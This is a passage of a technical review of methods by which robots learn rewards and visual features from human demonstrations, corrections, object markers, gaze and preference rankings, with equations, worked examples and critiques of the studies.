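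ASQ therefore compares each variance with simulated examples. For every possible set of features, the researchers simulated a person who attends to those features and ignores the rest. With four features, there are 16 such people, and each gave 20 demonstrations. The researchers repeatedly drew 10 demonstrations from a person's 20 and calculated the variance of each feature. This produced two reference distributions per feature, one for people who attended to it and one for people who ignored it. Both were close to a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for sample variances, so the researchers fitted that curve to each.

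The robot then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected. The probability of a set $H$, given the observed variances $\sigma_i^2$, is

$$P(H \mid \sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2) \propto P(H)\prod_{i} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 0 if feature $i$ is in the neglected set and 1 if it isn't, and $P(H)$ is the probability of the set before the robot looks at the variances. The robot picks the most probable set.

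To continue the example with invented likelihoods, suppose the laptop's variance has a likelihood of 0.010 if the person ignored the laptop and 0.001 if they attended to it. For the cup's variance, the likelihoods are 0.05 and 1. If all sets are equally probable beforehand, the results are:

| Neglected features | Product of likelihoods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 9% |
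| Laptop | 0.010 × 1 = 0.010 | 87% |
| Cup | 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | 0.4% |
| Both | 0.010 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 4% |

The robot would say it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, then ask for more demonstrations that take that distance into account.

The test can only find neglected features that vary. In the ten demonstrations with a red mug on the left, the mug's colour and position never change, so both have zero variance and look carefully controlled. The researchers mention features that stay constant in training as one source of ambiguity, but ASQ would pass over them because their variance is low. It is better suited to a distracted demonstrator who lets features vary than to one who always lays the table in the same way.

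### Learning from two kinds of demonstration

The person gave the original demonstrations without guidance and the new ones with the laptop in mind. ASQ assigns them different attention values:

| Demonstrations | Attention to the cup | Attention to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | High | Low |
| Requested | Low | High |

The robot looks for one set of weights $\theta$ that fits both groups. It minimizes an average of two losses, in proportion to the number of demonstrations in each group:

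$$L(\theta) = \frac{n_1 L_1(\theta) + n_2 L_2(\theta)}{n_1 + n_2}$$

$$L_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{\tau \in D_k}\sum_i \beta_i^{(k)}\theta_i\phi_i(\tau) + \log Z_k(\theta)$$

Here $D_1$ holds the $n_1$ original demonstrations, $D_2$ holds the $n_2$ requested ones, and $\beta_i^{(k)}$ is the attention to feature $i$ in group $k$. The term $Z_k$ sums the exponentials over all possible trajectories, like the integral in Masked IRL's loss.

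A simplified example shows the effect of the reweighting. Suppose the arm can pass either far from the laptop or near it, and the person chose the far path in 5 of 10 original demonstrations and 4 of 5 requested ones. If the robot counts all 15 equally, the far path's share is 60%, which corresponds to a weight of log(9/6) = 0.41. If it sets the attention to the laptop at 0 for the original group and 1 for the requested group, it counts only the requested group, so the share is 80% and the weight is log(4/1) = 1.39.

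This is the right correction if the person had neglected the laptop. If they were indifferent to it, the original 5 out of 10 was good evidence of that, and the robot has discarded it. The requested demonstrations could still reveal indifference by varying as much as before, but someone who has just been asked to focus on the laptop may keep clear of it to be helpful, even if they don't mind where the arm goes. The researchers suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

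### Simulated demonstrators

The main simulations used a seven-joint Jaco arm that carried a coffee cup across a table. The simulated person wanted the arm to stay away from a laptop and a person, stay close to the table and keep the cup upright. The simulated person gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more on request.

Merker and colleagues compared ASQ with robots that asked about random features and with an oracle that always asked about the neglected ones. They scored each method by the average true reward of the 20 trajectories that its learned reward ranked highest, scaled to the range of rewards in the test set. ASQ beat random questions whichever single feature the person had neglected, and it came close to the oracle. It also beat random questions when the person had neglected two features, by an amount that depended on the pair.

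When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward was high from the start. Trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low, so the robot had little to gain from asking. ASQ detects that a feature is neglected, but doesn't estimate how much this harms the robot's behaviour.

The test conditions were favourable because the simulated people followed the attention model that ASQ assumes and the reference distributions came from the same kind of simulated person. A real person's attention can drift during a single demonstration, but the model assumes it stays fixed. In one respect the simulation was harsher than real life, because a simulated person asked about one feature ignored all the others.

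### Twelve people and a Franka arm

The user study tested whether naming a feature leads to better demonstrations than other kinds of request. Twelve people, with an average age of 28.5 and moderate experience of robots, guided a Franka arm by hand. Each of them taught it in three conditions, in an order that the researchers balanced across participants:

- **No guidance.** The robot only requested a demonstration.
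- **Watching.** The robot carried out the movement it currently thought best, then requested a demonstration.
- **Explanation.** The robot named the feature it was uncertain about and requested a demonstration that focused on it.

After practising with the cup's tilt, participants gave three demonstrations for the distance to a person and three for the distance to a laptop. That made 216 demonstrations in total. The researchers combined each participant's demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the normalized reward changed:

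| Condition | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching | −0.016 |
| Explanation, with reweighting | +0.021 |
| Explanation, without reweighting | −0.017 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than the other two (p < .001), but the improvement was only about 2% of the range of possible rewards. In the main comparison, only the explanation condition used reweighting. Without it, explanations did no better than no guidance. When the researchers reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183).

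The researchers argue that reweighting is only justified after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't determine what the person was attending to. This is true of the requested demonstrations, but the variances suggest, before the robot asks anything, that the person neglected the laptop in the original ones. The robot could therefore discount the original demonstrations in every condition. The study doesn't separate the two parts of the reweighting, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on asking.

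Other measures showed no benefit. Workload scores were 28.1 without guidance, 28.3 after watching and 25.6 after an explanation (p = .480). Average demonstration times ranged from 14.6 to 17.3 seconds and did not differ significantly. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred watching said it gave them a specific path to repair, while those who preferred the explanation liked being told where to focus. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences in any of these measures.

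The explanations did change how people behaved. After an explanation, most participants reported emphasizing the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. Participants given an explanation also controlled the other features less tightly. In the task about the person, for example, distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants after an explanation as it did without guidance.

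However, people understood the explanation in two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far from it as possible. Others showed the robot a safe working distance and brought the arm closer than they had in the other conditions. The average distance barely changed, but its spread between participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137, in the study's normalized units. A robot that offered a choice between two movements, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*, would leave less room for this misunderstanding.

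The study left two parts of ASQ untested. The robot always named the right feature, so the results don't depend on the variance test. The researchers also told participants to care about all four features, so the study can't show whether ASQ can tell indifference from neglect.

### A push changes several features

A person who sees the arm heading for the laptop can push it away without waiting for a question. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat such a push as information about the reward. The robot works out how the push would change the rest of its path, then compares the features of the new path $\tau_h$ with those of the old one $\tau_r$:

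$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\left(\Phi(\tau_h) - \Phi(\tau_r)\right)$$

The vector $\Phi$ contains each feature's total along a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot gives more weight to keeping it close to the table.

In a study, 10 people needed significantly less force and time to correct a Jaco arm that learned from their pushes than one that yielded to each push and then returned to its old path. But a push rarely changes only one feature. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding, and the robot then learns that tilting is good.

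As a simple remedy, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed the most. Suppose a push raises the feature for closeness to the table by 0.4 and lowers the feature for keeping the cup upright by 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ordinary update changes the weights by +0.20 and −0.05, while the restricted update changes only the table's weight, by +0.20. In simulations with a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their body, the restriction reduced the number of moments at which the person had to intervene from 5.24 to 3.56. It made no difference when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

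Twelve people then tried both versions on the physical arm. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both the table and the cup, it learned a reward significantly closer to the right one with the restricted update. When only the table's weight was wrong, the restriction protected the cup's weight, which was already right, but the robot learned the table distance less well (p < .001). Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the restricted update, though the time they took and the force they used didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

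The feature that changes most isn't always the one the person meant to change. If straightening a tilted cup also lowers the arm a long way, the robot will learn about the table and ignore the cup. Language can help identify the intended change. In the simulated-arm experiment by Abi Nader and colleagues, a version that used only the language model's estimate was about as accurate as the full method. The prompt for that version described the push, so it still included physical information.

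### Feature traces

Choosing the largest change also fails when the feature the person cares about isn't on the robot's list, because the robot will attribute the push to a feature that is. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still assumes that one of its explanations is right. The paper proposes having the robot estimate how well its features can explain the person's input.

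*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimate to decide when the robot needs a new feature. It treats the person's push as a noisily rational choice and estimates how rational the person appears. A hard push that improves none of the known features looks irrational. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

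The person does this with feature traces. A feature trace is a movement along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. A neural network learns a value between 0 and 1 for each state by comparing pairs of states. The probability $P(s \succ s')$ that state $s$ has the higher value follows the noisily rational formula for choosing between two trajectories, with feature values in place of rewards. Training minimizes this loss:

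$$L = -\sum_{s \succ s'}\log P(s \succ s') - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \sim s'}\log\left[P(s \succ s')\,P(s' \succ s)\right]$$

The first sum covers pairs from the same trace, in which the earlier state $s$ should have the higher value. The second covers pairs that should have equal values. By default, all traces start at about 1 and end at about 0, so the loss treats any two starting states as equal, and any two end states. Just ten traces of 39 states each provide 7,500 comparisons, with 741 ordered pairs per trace and 90 equal pairs overall.

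After learning the feature, the robot adds it to its list and goes back to the original push to learn the weight.

In tests, experts taught a Jaco arm six features. For most of them, ten traces were enough to reproduce the right pattern across the arm's reach, including places far from the traces. In three tasks with one feature missing, FERL learned the reward more accurately than a neural network trained on full demonstrations.

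A network trained on feature traces can still learn the wrong thing. The arm's positions and rotations were correlated in the data, which made it difficult to train the network on both together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, depending on the feature. An ordinary user wouldn't know this was necessary.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, moving the arm with a cursor because the pandemic prevented in-person tests. Their features had far lower errors than untrained networks and didn't differ significantly from the experts' features (p = .096). Rewards that used these features were more accurate than rewards learned from experts' demonstrations on the physical robot. But the researchers told participants which feature to teach, whereas an owner who pushed the arm away on instinct would first have to work out what they objected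 to.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach the robot every feature separately before it learns any reward. The person no longer has to push the robot to reveal a missing feature, but does have to know all the features in advance.

### Moving the laptop and leaving the arm alone

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects or changes their properties until the motion is acceptable. The robot's path, speed and posture stay fixed, so none of them can explain the correction. Counterfactual demonstrations also involve edited scenes, but software chooses those edits to explain a failure, while here the robot learns from the person's edits.

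Suppose a laptop and a cup stand 5 cm apart, with the gripper directly above the laptop. The person wants the gripper to keep away from the laptop and doesn't care about the cup. They could move the gripper 40 cm away from both objects, or move the laptop 40 cm in the same direction. These are the horizontal distances in centimetres:

| Scene | Gripper to laptop | Gripper to cup | Laptop to cup |
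|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gripper moved | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Laptop moved | 40 | 5 | 45 |

Moving the gripper increases its distance from both objects, so the robot can't tell which one mattered. Moving the laptop leaves the gripper's distance from the cup unchanged, which rules out the cup as the thing to avoid. But the person might have wanted the laptop away from the cup, so moving an object identifies that object but not necessarily the relationship that mattered. If the person gives both corrections, only the distance between the gripper and the laptop increases both times.

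The researchers' method, FERRET, learns from feature traces in which either the arm or an object moves. They collect the traces in extended reality, with a virtual arm that can start directly above a laptop without any danger of damage. Their relational model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type and properties such as "open", "fragile" or "hot". It gives each object a score and combines the scores:

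$$\phi(x) = \text{softplus}\left(T\log\sum_{o}\exp\left(g(r_o(x))/T\right)\right)$$

Here $r_o(x)$ is the description of object $o$ in scene $x$, $g$ is the neural network that scores it, and $T$ is a constant set to 0.5. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest score, so the most important object dominates the result. The softplus function keeps the result positive, and the researchers then scale it to between 0 and 1. Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the gripper to the right. Two other models represent the scene as a graph that links objects to each other as well as to the gripper.

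The researchers compared these models with FERL in three scenarios:

- **A laptop to avoid.** All the models learned the feature when the arm moved. When the laptop moved, only the relational model learned it equally well. The graph models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and FERL learned only small patches above the laptop.
- **A laptop next to a harmless cup.** When the arm moved, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the laptop moved, the relational model learned something close to the right feature.
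- **A laptop to avoid only when carrying an open cup.** FERL has no input for whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models had almost no error with the closed cup.

The scenario with the harmless cup provides the best evidence for environment edits. The relational model failed with one kind of trace and succeeded with the other, so its design can't explain the difference. FERL's failures are harder to interpret because it received object positions but would have had to learn that relative position matters, and the researchers didn't test it with relative positions as inputs. The open-cup scenario used only traces in which the arm moved, so it shows the value of describing objects' properties but not of editing the scene.

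The researchers made all the traces themselves. They plan a user study on when people would choose to move an object and when they would move the arm. The study matters because people move laptops for many reasons, and a robot that treats every such move as a correction would learn preferences they don't have. Some edits, such as moving a stove, are also impractical outside extended reality. Rearranging objects can't correct the robot's speed or posture, so a push or a trace remains the natural way to do that. Ngui and colleagues present the two kinds of correction as complementary.

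### The list behind the question

ASQ can only ask about features on its list. If the list were long, it would ask about too many of them, because features nobody cares about naturally vary widely. The researchers therefore have a language model filter the list first. They added four irrelevant features to the simulation, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and asked GPT-5.2 about each feature separately. With the filter, ASQ matched or beat the random questions in every test.

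They also justify the filter by the number of sets the robot has to consider, which grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. This reason is weaker because the test treats the variances as independent and GPT-5.2 judges each feature separately, so the robot could check the features one at a time and reach the same answer.

The filter has the same difficulty with personal preferences as FLEX. GPT-5.2 was instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect clearly bad results from ignoring it, and to remove it when in doubt. In the simulations, the demonstrator never cared about the bowl, so removing it as a feature could only help. But if the bowl is an heirloom and the filter removes that feature, the robot can't ask about it.

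FERL suits this situation better, because the robot would ask for feature traces if someone pushed its arm away from the bowl and the known features couldn't explain the push. Its network can then learn the new feature from the positions of the arm and the objects, without anyone having to name it. It still can't learn a feature that depends on information it doesn't receive, such as whether a cup is open. FERRET includes such properties, but someone has to enter them by hand for every object. If nobody has marked a pan as hot, moving it away from the arm may teach the robot to avoid all pans.

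## Marking relevant objects during demonstrations

With ASQ, the robot asks about a neglected feature after the person finishes demonstrating. CIVIL, the 2025 method by Dai and colleagues, collects this kind of information during the demonstrations. The person sticks markers on the objects that matter and says aloud what they are doing or looking at.

In the coffee example, a bowl always stands beside the cup. To prevent causal confusion, the person marks the cup and the coffee machine but not the bowl. *RECON* (Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same laboratory, located relevant objects with Bluetooth sensors. CIVIL uses printed markers that a camera can read, and also uses speech.

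### From a marked cup to a masked image

Software can use the black-and-white pattern on each marker to calculate the marker's position and angle in a camera image. For the real-robot tests, the researchers used 2 cm cubes with patterns on five faces and reusable adhesive on the sixth. A marker on the side of the cup lets the robot track the cup throughout the demonstration.

For a relevant feature that isn't a position, such as an indicator light, the person can say "look at the light on the coffee machine". Speech recognition turns this into text, and an image model draws a box around each object the person mentions. Software also draws boxes around the marked objects, then sets every pixel outside the boxes to zero, so the bowl turns black and the cup and the machine stay visible.

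After the demonstrations, the person removes the markers, and software paints over them in the recorded images. Otherwise the policy could learn to look for a black-and-white square that won't be there later.

Language-guided abstraction also hides objects, but it uses a language model to choose them from the instruction. CIVIL lets the person choose and keeps the original pixels inside each box, so the policy can still detect whether a light is on. Those pixels also show irrelevant properties, such as the colour of a marked mug.

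### Training with the mask, then without it

Training has two phases. In the first, a network called the encoder turns each masked image into a short list of features. The explicit features have to match the marker readings. The implicit features can represent anything else that helps predict the person's actions, such as whether the light is on. The encoder and the policy train together to minimize

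$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(u \mid x, f_\psi(x,y'))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log h(b \mid f_\psi(x,y')_{\text{explicit}})\right]$$

- $x$ is the state of the arm, and $y'$ is the masked image.
- $f_\psi$ is the encoder.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $u$ is the person's action.
- $b$ is the marker reading.
- $h$ predicts the marker reading from the explicit features.

The first term rewards the policy for giving the person's actions a high probability. The second rewards the encoder for features that reveal where the markers were. In the experiments, $h$ passed the features through unchanged, so the encoder simply learned to output the markers' positions and angles. (The full policy also receives recent states and features, and images from a second camera on the arm.)

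After this phase alone, the robot would still need a masked image whenever it worked. The second phase removes that requirement. The researchers freeze the encoder and the policy, then train another encoder, $c_\lambda$, to produce the same features from the original image $y$:

$$L_{\text{causal}} = \sum \lVert f_\psi(x,y') - c_\lambda(x,y) \rVert^2$$

In use, the new encoder takes ordinary camera images and passes its features to the frozen policy. Nobody has to attach markers or name objects, and the robot doesn't need software to outline the objects.

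However, the new encoder's input images include the bowl again. Suppose the cup is at 40 cm along the counter in one recording and 60 cm in another, with the bowl always 10 cm to its left. The first encoder receives no image of the bowl, so it has to locate the cup directly. The new one could match the first encoder's output by locating the bowl and adding 10 cm. If the cup is later at 40 cm and the bowl at 70 cm, that shortcut places the cup at 80 cm. Dai and colleagues expect the second phase to focus the new encoder on the relevant regions, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

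Optional extra data, which the researchers call play data, can break the link. The person rearranges the objects and records images with markers and words, without demonstrating the task. If the bowl is in a different place relative to the cup each time, the shortcut produces errors. The researchers introduce play data mainly to help the robot find the cup in new places, but it may be just as important for separating the cup from the bowl.

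### Does the need for data grow exponentially?

Dai and colleagues support the use of compact features with a proposition: the data needed to learn a linear policy grows exponentially with its number of features. Their proof considers $N$ samples with $d$ independent features, each with variance $\sigma_\phi^2$. The person's actions contain random errors with variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. With many samples, ordinary least squares estimates each weight with a variance of about $\sigma_\epsilon^2/(N\sigma_\phi^2)$. For one component of the action, the expected total squared error in the weights is therefore

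$$E \approx \frac{d\,\sigma_\epsilon^2}{N\sigma_\phi^2}$$

To keep this error constant, $N$ has to grow in proportion to $d$. For example, 10 features need about 100 samples and 20 features need about 200 if the two variances are equal and the acceptable error is 0.1.

The paper measures uncertainty by entropy instead. With the constants included, its formula is

$$H = \frac{d}{2}\ln\left(\frac{2\pi e\,\sigma_\epsilon^2}{N\sigma_\phi^2}\right)$$

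This entropy is roughly the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that remain plausible. It combines the uncertainty in all the weights into one number, which is useful for showing how extra samples reduce that uncertainty when the number of features is fixed.

The researchers interpret the formula as uncertainty that rises linearly with $d$ and falls with the logarithm of $N$. If these were separate terms, $N$ would have to grow exponentially to offset an increase in $d$. But $d$ multiplies the logarithm of $N$ as well. Solving for the number of samples that gives a chosen entropy $H_0$ shows the effect:

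$$N = \frac{2\pi e\,\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\phi^2}\,e^{-2H_0/d}$$

For a fixed $H_0$, this never grows exponentially with $d$, and it can fall. With equal variances, 10 features and 100 samples give an entropy of −8.8. Twenty features reach the same entropy with about 41 samples, but the squared error is about five times as large. Volumes in 10 and 20 dimensions aren't comparable, just as an area isn't comparable with a volume.

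The proof therefore doesn't establish exponential growth. Growth can be exponential when a learner assumes almost nothing about the policy and needs examples of every combination of feature values, since 10 values for each of $d$ features make $10^d$ combinations, but the proposition is about linear policies. Linear growth is still reason enough to use compact features. The main camera image in the simulations contains 120,000 numbers, so if the data needed grows linearly, replacing the image with 12 sufficient features would reduce it by a factor of about 10,000.

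Their other mathematical argument, that demonstrations can't separate features that always vary together, is sound.

### Three tasks in CALVIN

CALVIN is a simulator in which a robot arm works at a bench with coloured blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb. The researchers used three tasks:

| Task | What the robot had to do | Positions given by markers |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | Lift a red block | Red block |
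| Sliding | Open the drawer if the bulb was on, or move the door if it was off | Drawer and door |
| Stacking | Put the red block on the blue one if the bulb was on, or on the pink one if it was off | Blue and pink blocks |

They compared CIVIL with five alternatives:

- **Behaviour cloning** learns from the demonstrated actions alone.
- **BYOL** first learns image features that stay the same when software crops, flips or recolours an image.
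- **CLIP** starts with features that a network has learned from images and captions.
- **VIOLA** uses boxes around five objects, including the relevant one.
- **Task-VIOLA** uses only the objects that a person has indicated.

They trained each method ten times with each number of demonstrations, up to 120, and tested every policy in 100 scenes. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than all the alternatives at picking (p < .01) and stacking (p < .001).

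The picking task also tested new positions. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. On the left and right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the alternatives more than 50%.

Play data may explain much of CIVIL's advantage in the centre. For picking and stacking, the researchers collected as much play data as demonstration data. The play data came from randomly arranged scenes labelled with the blocks' positions. If some of these scenes had the red block in the centre, CIVIL had learned to locate it there, though not how to reach for it. BYOL also received the play images, but not the positions. A fairer baseline would have trained an ordinary policy's image encoder on the same labelled scenes.

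The sliding task isolates the effect of the masks better, because the researchers don't report using play data for it, and the markers for the drawer and door added little since neither moved. CIVIL still did significantly better than four of the alternatives. Behaviour cloning did surprisingly well, though, and the paper reports no significance test between it and CIVIL.

### Clutter around a real arm

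On a Franka arm, the researchers deliberately paired each target with an irrelevant object during training, then broke the pairing in the tests:

| Task | Pairing in training | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | Tomato can with vegetables, sauce bottle with meat | 20 | 40 |
| Press a red button | Yellow cup behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | Bowl in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
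| Pull a bowl to the centre | Eggplant in the bowl, carrot in front | 20 | 24 |

An expert gave the demonstrations with a joystick. The alternatives were Task-VIOLA and FiLM, which uses the person's words to adjust the image features. The researchers trained and tested each method three times.

They called a scene "seen" if the target was in a part of the table where it had appeared during training, and "unseen" if it was in a new part. The irrelevant objects had new, random positions in both. Seen scenes therefore test mainly whether clutter confuses the robot, while unseen scenes also test whether it can handle a new target position. (In the cooking task, the pan never moved.)

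CIVIL had a significantly higher success rate than both alternatives on all four tasks and did particularly well in unseen scenes. Task-VIOLA succeeded less than 15% of the time. Most of the rates appear only in a chart. On the project's website, Dai and colleagues report that with the other methods, the robot sometimes went to the wrong place or moved less precisely when the irrelevant objects were in new positions.

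Task-VIOLA's low score is weak evidence against marking objects on a screen, because its policy also received features from the whole image, including the clutter. Task-VIOLA also had to outline the objects while the robot worked, and it often lost track of them when the gripper touched them. CIVIL avoids this problem because it outlines objects only in the recorded images.

The comparison with FiLM is more informative, because FiLM also received the person's words. But CIVIL added markers, masks and a second training phase, and the researchers didn't test it without markers or without words. The masks can't explain all of CIVIL's results. In the pulling task, for example, a box around the bowl would also contain the eggplant, so the mask would leave both visible.

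### Five minutes of teaching

Ten people from a university then taught the arm to pick up a cup and put it under a coffee machine. Each taught it once with markers and speech and once with demonstrations alone. They had five minutes per round, including the time to attach markers and collect any play data. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds.

The researchers combined everyone's demonstrations and drew about seven minutes' worth at random for each method. They trained each policy three times and tested it in nine scenes:

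| | CIVIL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrations per person in five minutes | 9 | 11 |
| Demonstrations used for training | 13 | 15 |
| Robot failed to pick up the cup | 15% | 48% |
| Robot brought the cup to the machine | More than 77% | About 40% |

The result shows that using markers and speech can produce a better policy than spending the same time on more demonstrations. The paper's abstract also claims that CIVIL reduces total teaching time, but the study didn't show this because it held the time fixed. The researchers mixed demonstrations from different people, so it is unclear how well a robot would learn from one person's nine demonstrations.

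If the percentages come from 27 test runs per method, CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in about 21 runs and behaviour cloning in about 11. CIVIL failed to pick up the cup in about 4 runs and behaviour cloning in about 13, so most of the gap came from picking up the cup. The cup always started in the same place, and the clutter was in random positions during training. The study is therefore better evidence that CIVIL helps a robot learn precise movements from few demonstrations than that it prevents the confusion between the cup and the bowl. Dai and colleagues also say the markers made the robot more precise at picking up and releasing the cup.

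Participants used seven-point scales to rate how intuitive markers and speech were and how easily they fitted into the demonstrations. Both averages were significantly above the neutral score of 4 (p < .001). The researchers had predicted that CIVIL would be as intuitive as ordinary demonstrations, but the ratings can't test this because the questions covered only markers and speech. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

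The software matched participants' words to a prepared list of the objects in the room, so "black Keurig" became "black coffee maker". In someone's kitchen, it would have to recognize objects without such a list.

### What people look at

CIVIL depends on people to mark or mention everything that matters. If someone forgets the coffee machine, the mask hides it. Dai and colleagues suggest that the robot could remind people during the demonstrations.

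With eye tracking, demonstrators don't have to decide what to mark. *Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision* describes gaze as a continuous signal that is easy to obtain and correlates strongly with the parts of a scene that cause a driver's actions. In de Haan and colleagues' dashboard light example, a driver about to brake would probably be looking at the road, so gaze could help keep the policy from relying on the light.

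One way to use gaze is to add a penalty when the policy's attention differs from the person's. Suppose a policy gives 30% of its attention to the cup and 40% to the bowl, while the person looks at the cup 80% of the time and never at the bowl. The penalty would shift the policy's attention from the bowl to the cup.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows this effect in attention maps. Without gaze, the model's attention often spread over irrelevant background. Training with gaze concentrated it on the regions the instruction referred to, such as a bowl on a stove. Training with a uniform map instead of real gaze left attention diffuse, which suggests that the content of the gaze data was responsible for the improvement. But the training pushes attention toward human gaze, so the maps are weaker evidence than success in scenes with rearranged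 objects would be. A policy can also attend to the cup but wrongly rely on its colour.

Gaze and markers miss different things:

| | Markers and speech | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work for the person | Attaching markers and speaking | Little once the eye tracker is set up |
| Likely omissions | Objects the person forgets or doesn't realize matter | Objects the person remembers or sees from the corner of their eye |
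| Likely false signals | Objects the person marks or mentions by mistake | Objects that merely catch the eye |
| Information about position | A marker's position and angle in space | A point in the person's view |

Gaze can also show when an object matters. Someone making coffee may look first at the cup and then at the machine, whereas markers on both stay there throughout the demonstration and so don't show when each one matters. But a person who glances at a nearby bowl may be checking that the robot's arm won't hit it, in which case the bowl matters, or may just have noticed it. They could clarify by saying "watch out for the bowl".

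Gaze may also depend on how someone controls the robot. A person with a joystick might watch the gripper closely, while someone who moves objects by hand might look ahead to the next one. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) studies gaze in pick-and-place tasks with different demonstration devices. *GazeAct* (2026) provides a dataset of manipulation tasks with recorded human gaze. Using it could mean that a robot's owner doesn't have to wear an eye tracker, but other people's gaze can't show that this owner cares about a particular mug.

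## Learning visual features from preference comparisons

CIVIL requires someone to mark or mention every relevant object. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), in which a person only has to rank videos of robot behaviour, without naming any features. RAPL uses the rankings to train an image encoder so that distances between videos reflect the person's choices.

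For example, the owner of a robot that tidies a kitchen counter may want plates stacked by colour, cups moved one at a time and the espresso machine left alone. The substitute tasks that engineers often use to train encoders contain no information about these preferences.

### Which video is closer?

RAPL defines alignment with triplets of videos:

$$S_\phi = \{(i, j, k) : d(\phi(i), \phi(j)) < d(\phi(i), \phi(k))\}$$

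Here $\phi$ is an encoder, $\phi(i)$ is its output for every frame of video $i$, and $d$ is a distance between two videos. The set contains every triplet in which $j$ is closer to $i$ than $k$ is. A robot's encoder is aligned with a person if both give the same set. The definition comes from Sucholutsky and Griffiths's work on representational alignment. Unlike Bobu and colleagues' formula, it doesn't require anyone to know the values of the person's features.

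The set is infinite, so the person judges only a sample. They rank three videos by preference instead of judging how similar they are, and the method treats the best as $i$, the middle one as $j$ and the worst as $k$. Suppose the best run avoids the espresso machine and stacks the plates correctly, the middle run mixes up the plates, and the worst run hits the machine. The ranking places the middle run closer to the best one than the worst run is, because this person minds mixed-up plates less than hitting the machine. The distances therefore reflect the person's priorities as well as the features they care about, so the encoder learns part of the reward.

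To allow for mistakes, Tian and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options:

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

This is the noisily rational formula with negative distances in place of rewards. (Feature traces use a similar model to compare single states.) Training adjusts the encoder to make the person's rankings more probable.

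### Matching two videos frame by frame

The method still needs a distance between two videos, which may show the same events at different speeds. RAPL uses optimal transport, a way to match two collections at the lowest total cost. Suppose the robot's video and a preferred video have two frames each, and the distances between their encoded frames are:

| | Preferred frame 1 | Preferred frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
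| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each frame has a weight of one half. The direct pairing costs 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The crossed pairing costs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. A frame can also divide its weight between two partners, but any such mixture costs more than 0.15, so the direct pairing gives the distance. In general,

$$d(i,j) = \min_\mu \sum_t \sum_{t'} \mu_{t,t'}\, c(t,t')$$

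where $c(t,t')$ is the distance between frame $t$ of one video and frame $t'$ of the other, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the weight matched between them. In practice, the researchers add a term that spreads the weights slightly, which makes the calculation much faster.

If the best video in a triplet is at a distance of 0.15 from one video and 0.85 from another, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 67% chance that the person ranks the closer video higher. If they do, training increases the difference between the two distances.

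Once the encoder is trained, the same matching provides the reward. Each frame of the robot's run receives minus its share of the cost:

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} \mu^*_{t,t'}\, c(t,t')$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the optimal matching. In the example, the two frames receive rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. The robot gets a higher reward when its video more closely resembles the preferred one in the features the encoder kept.

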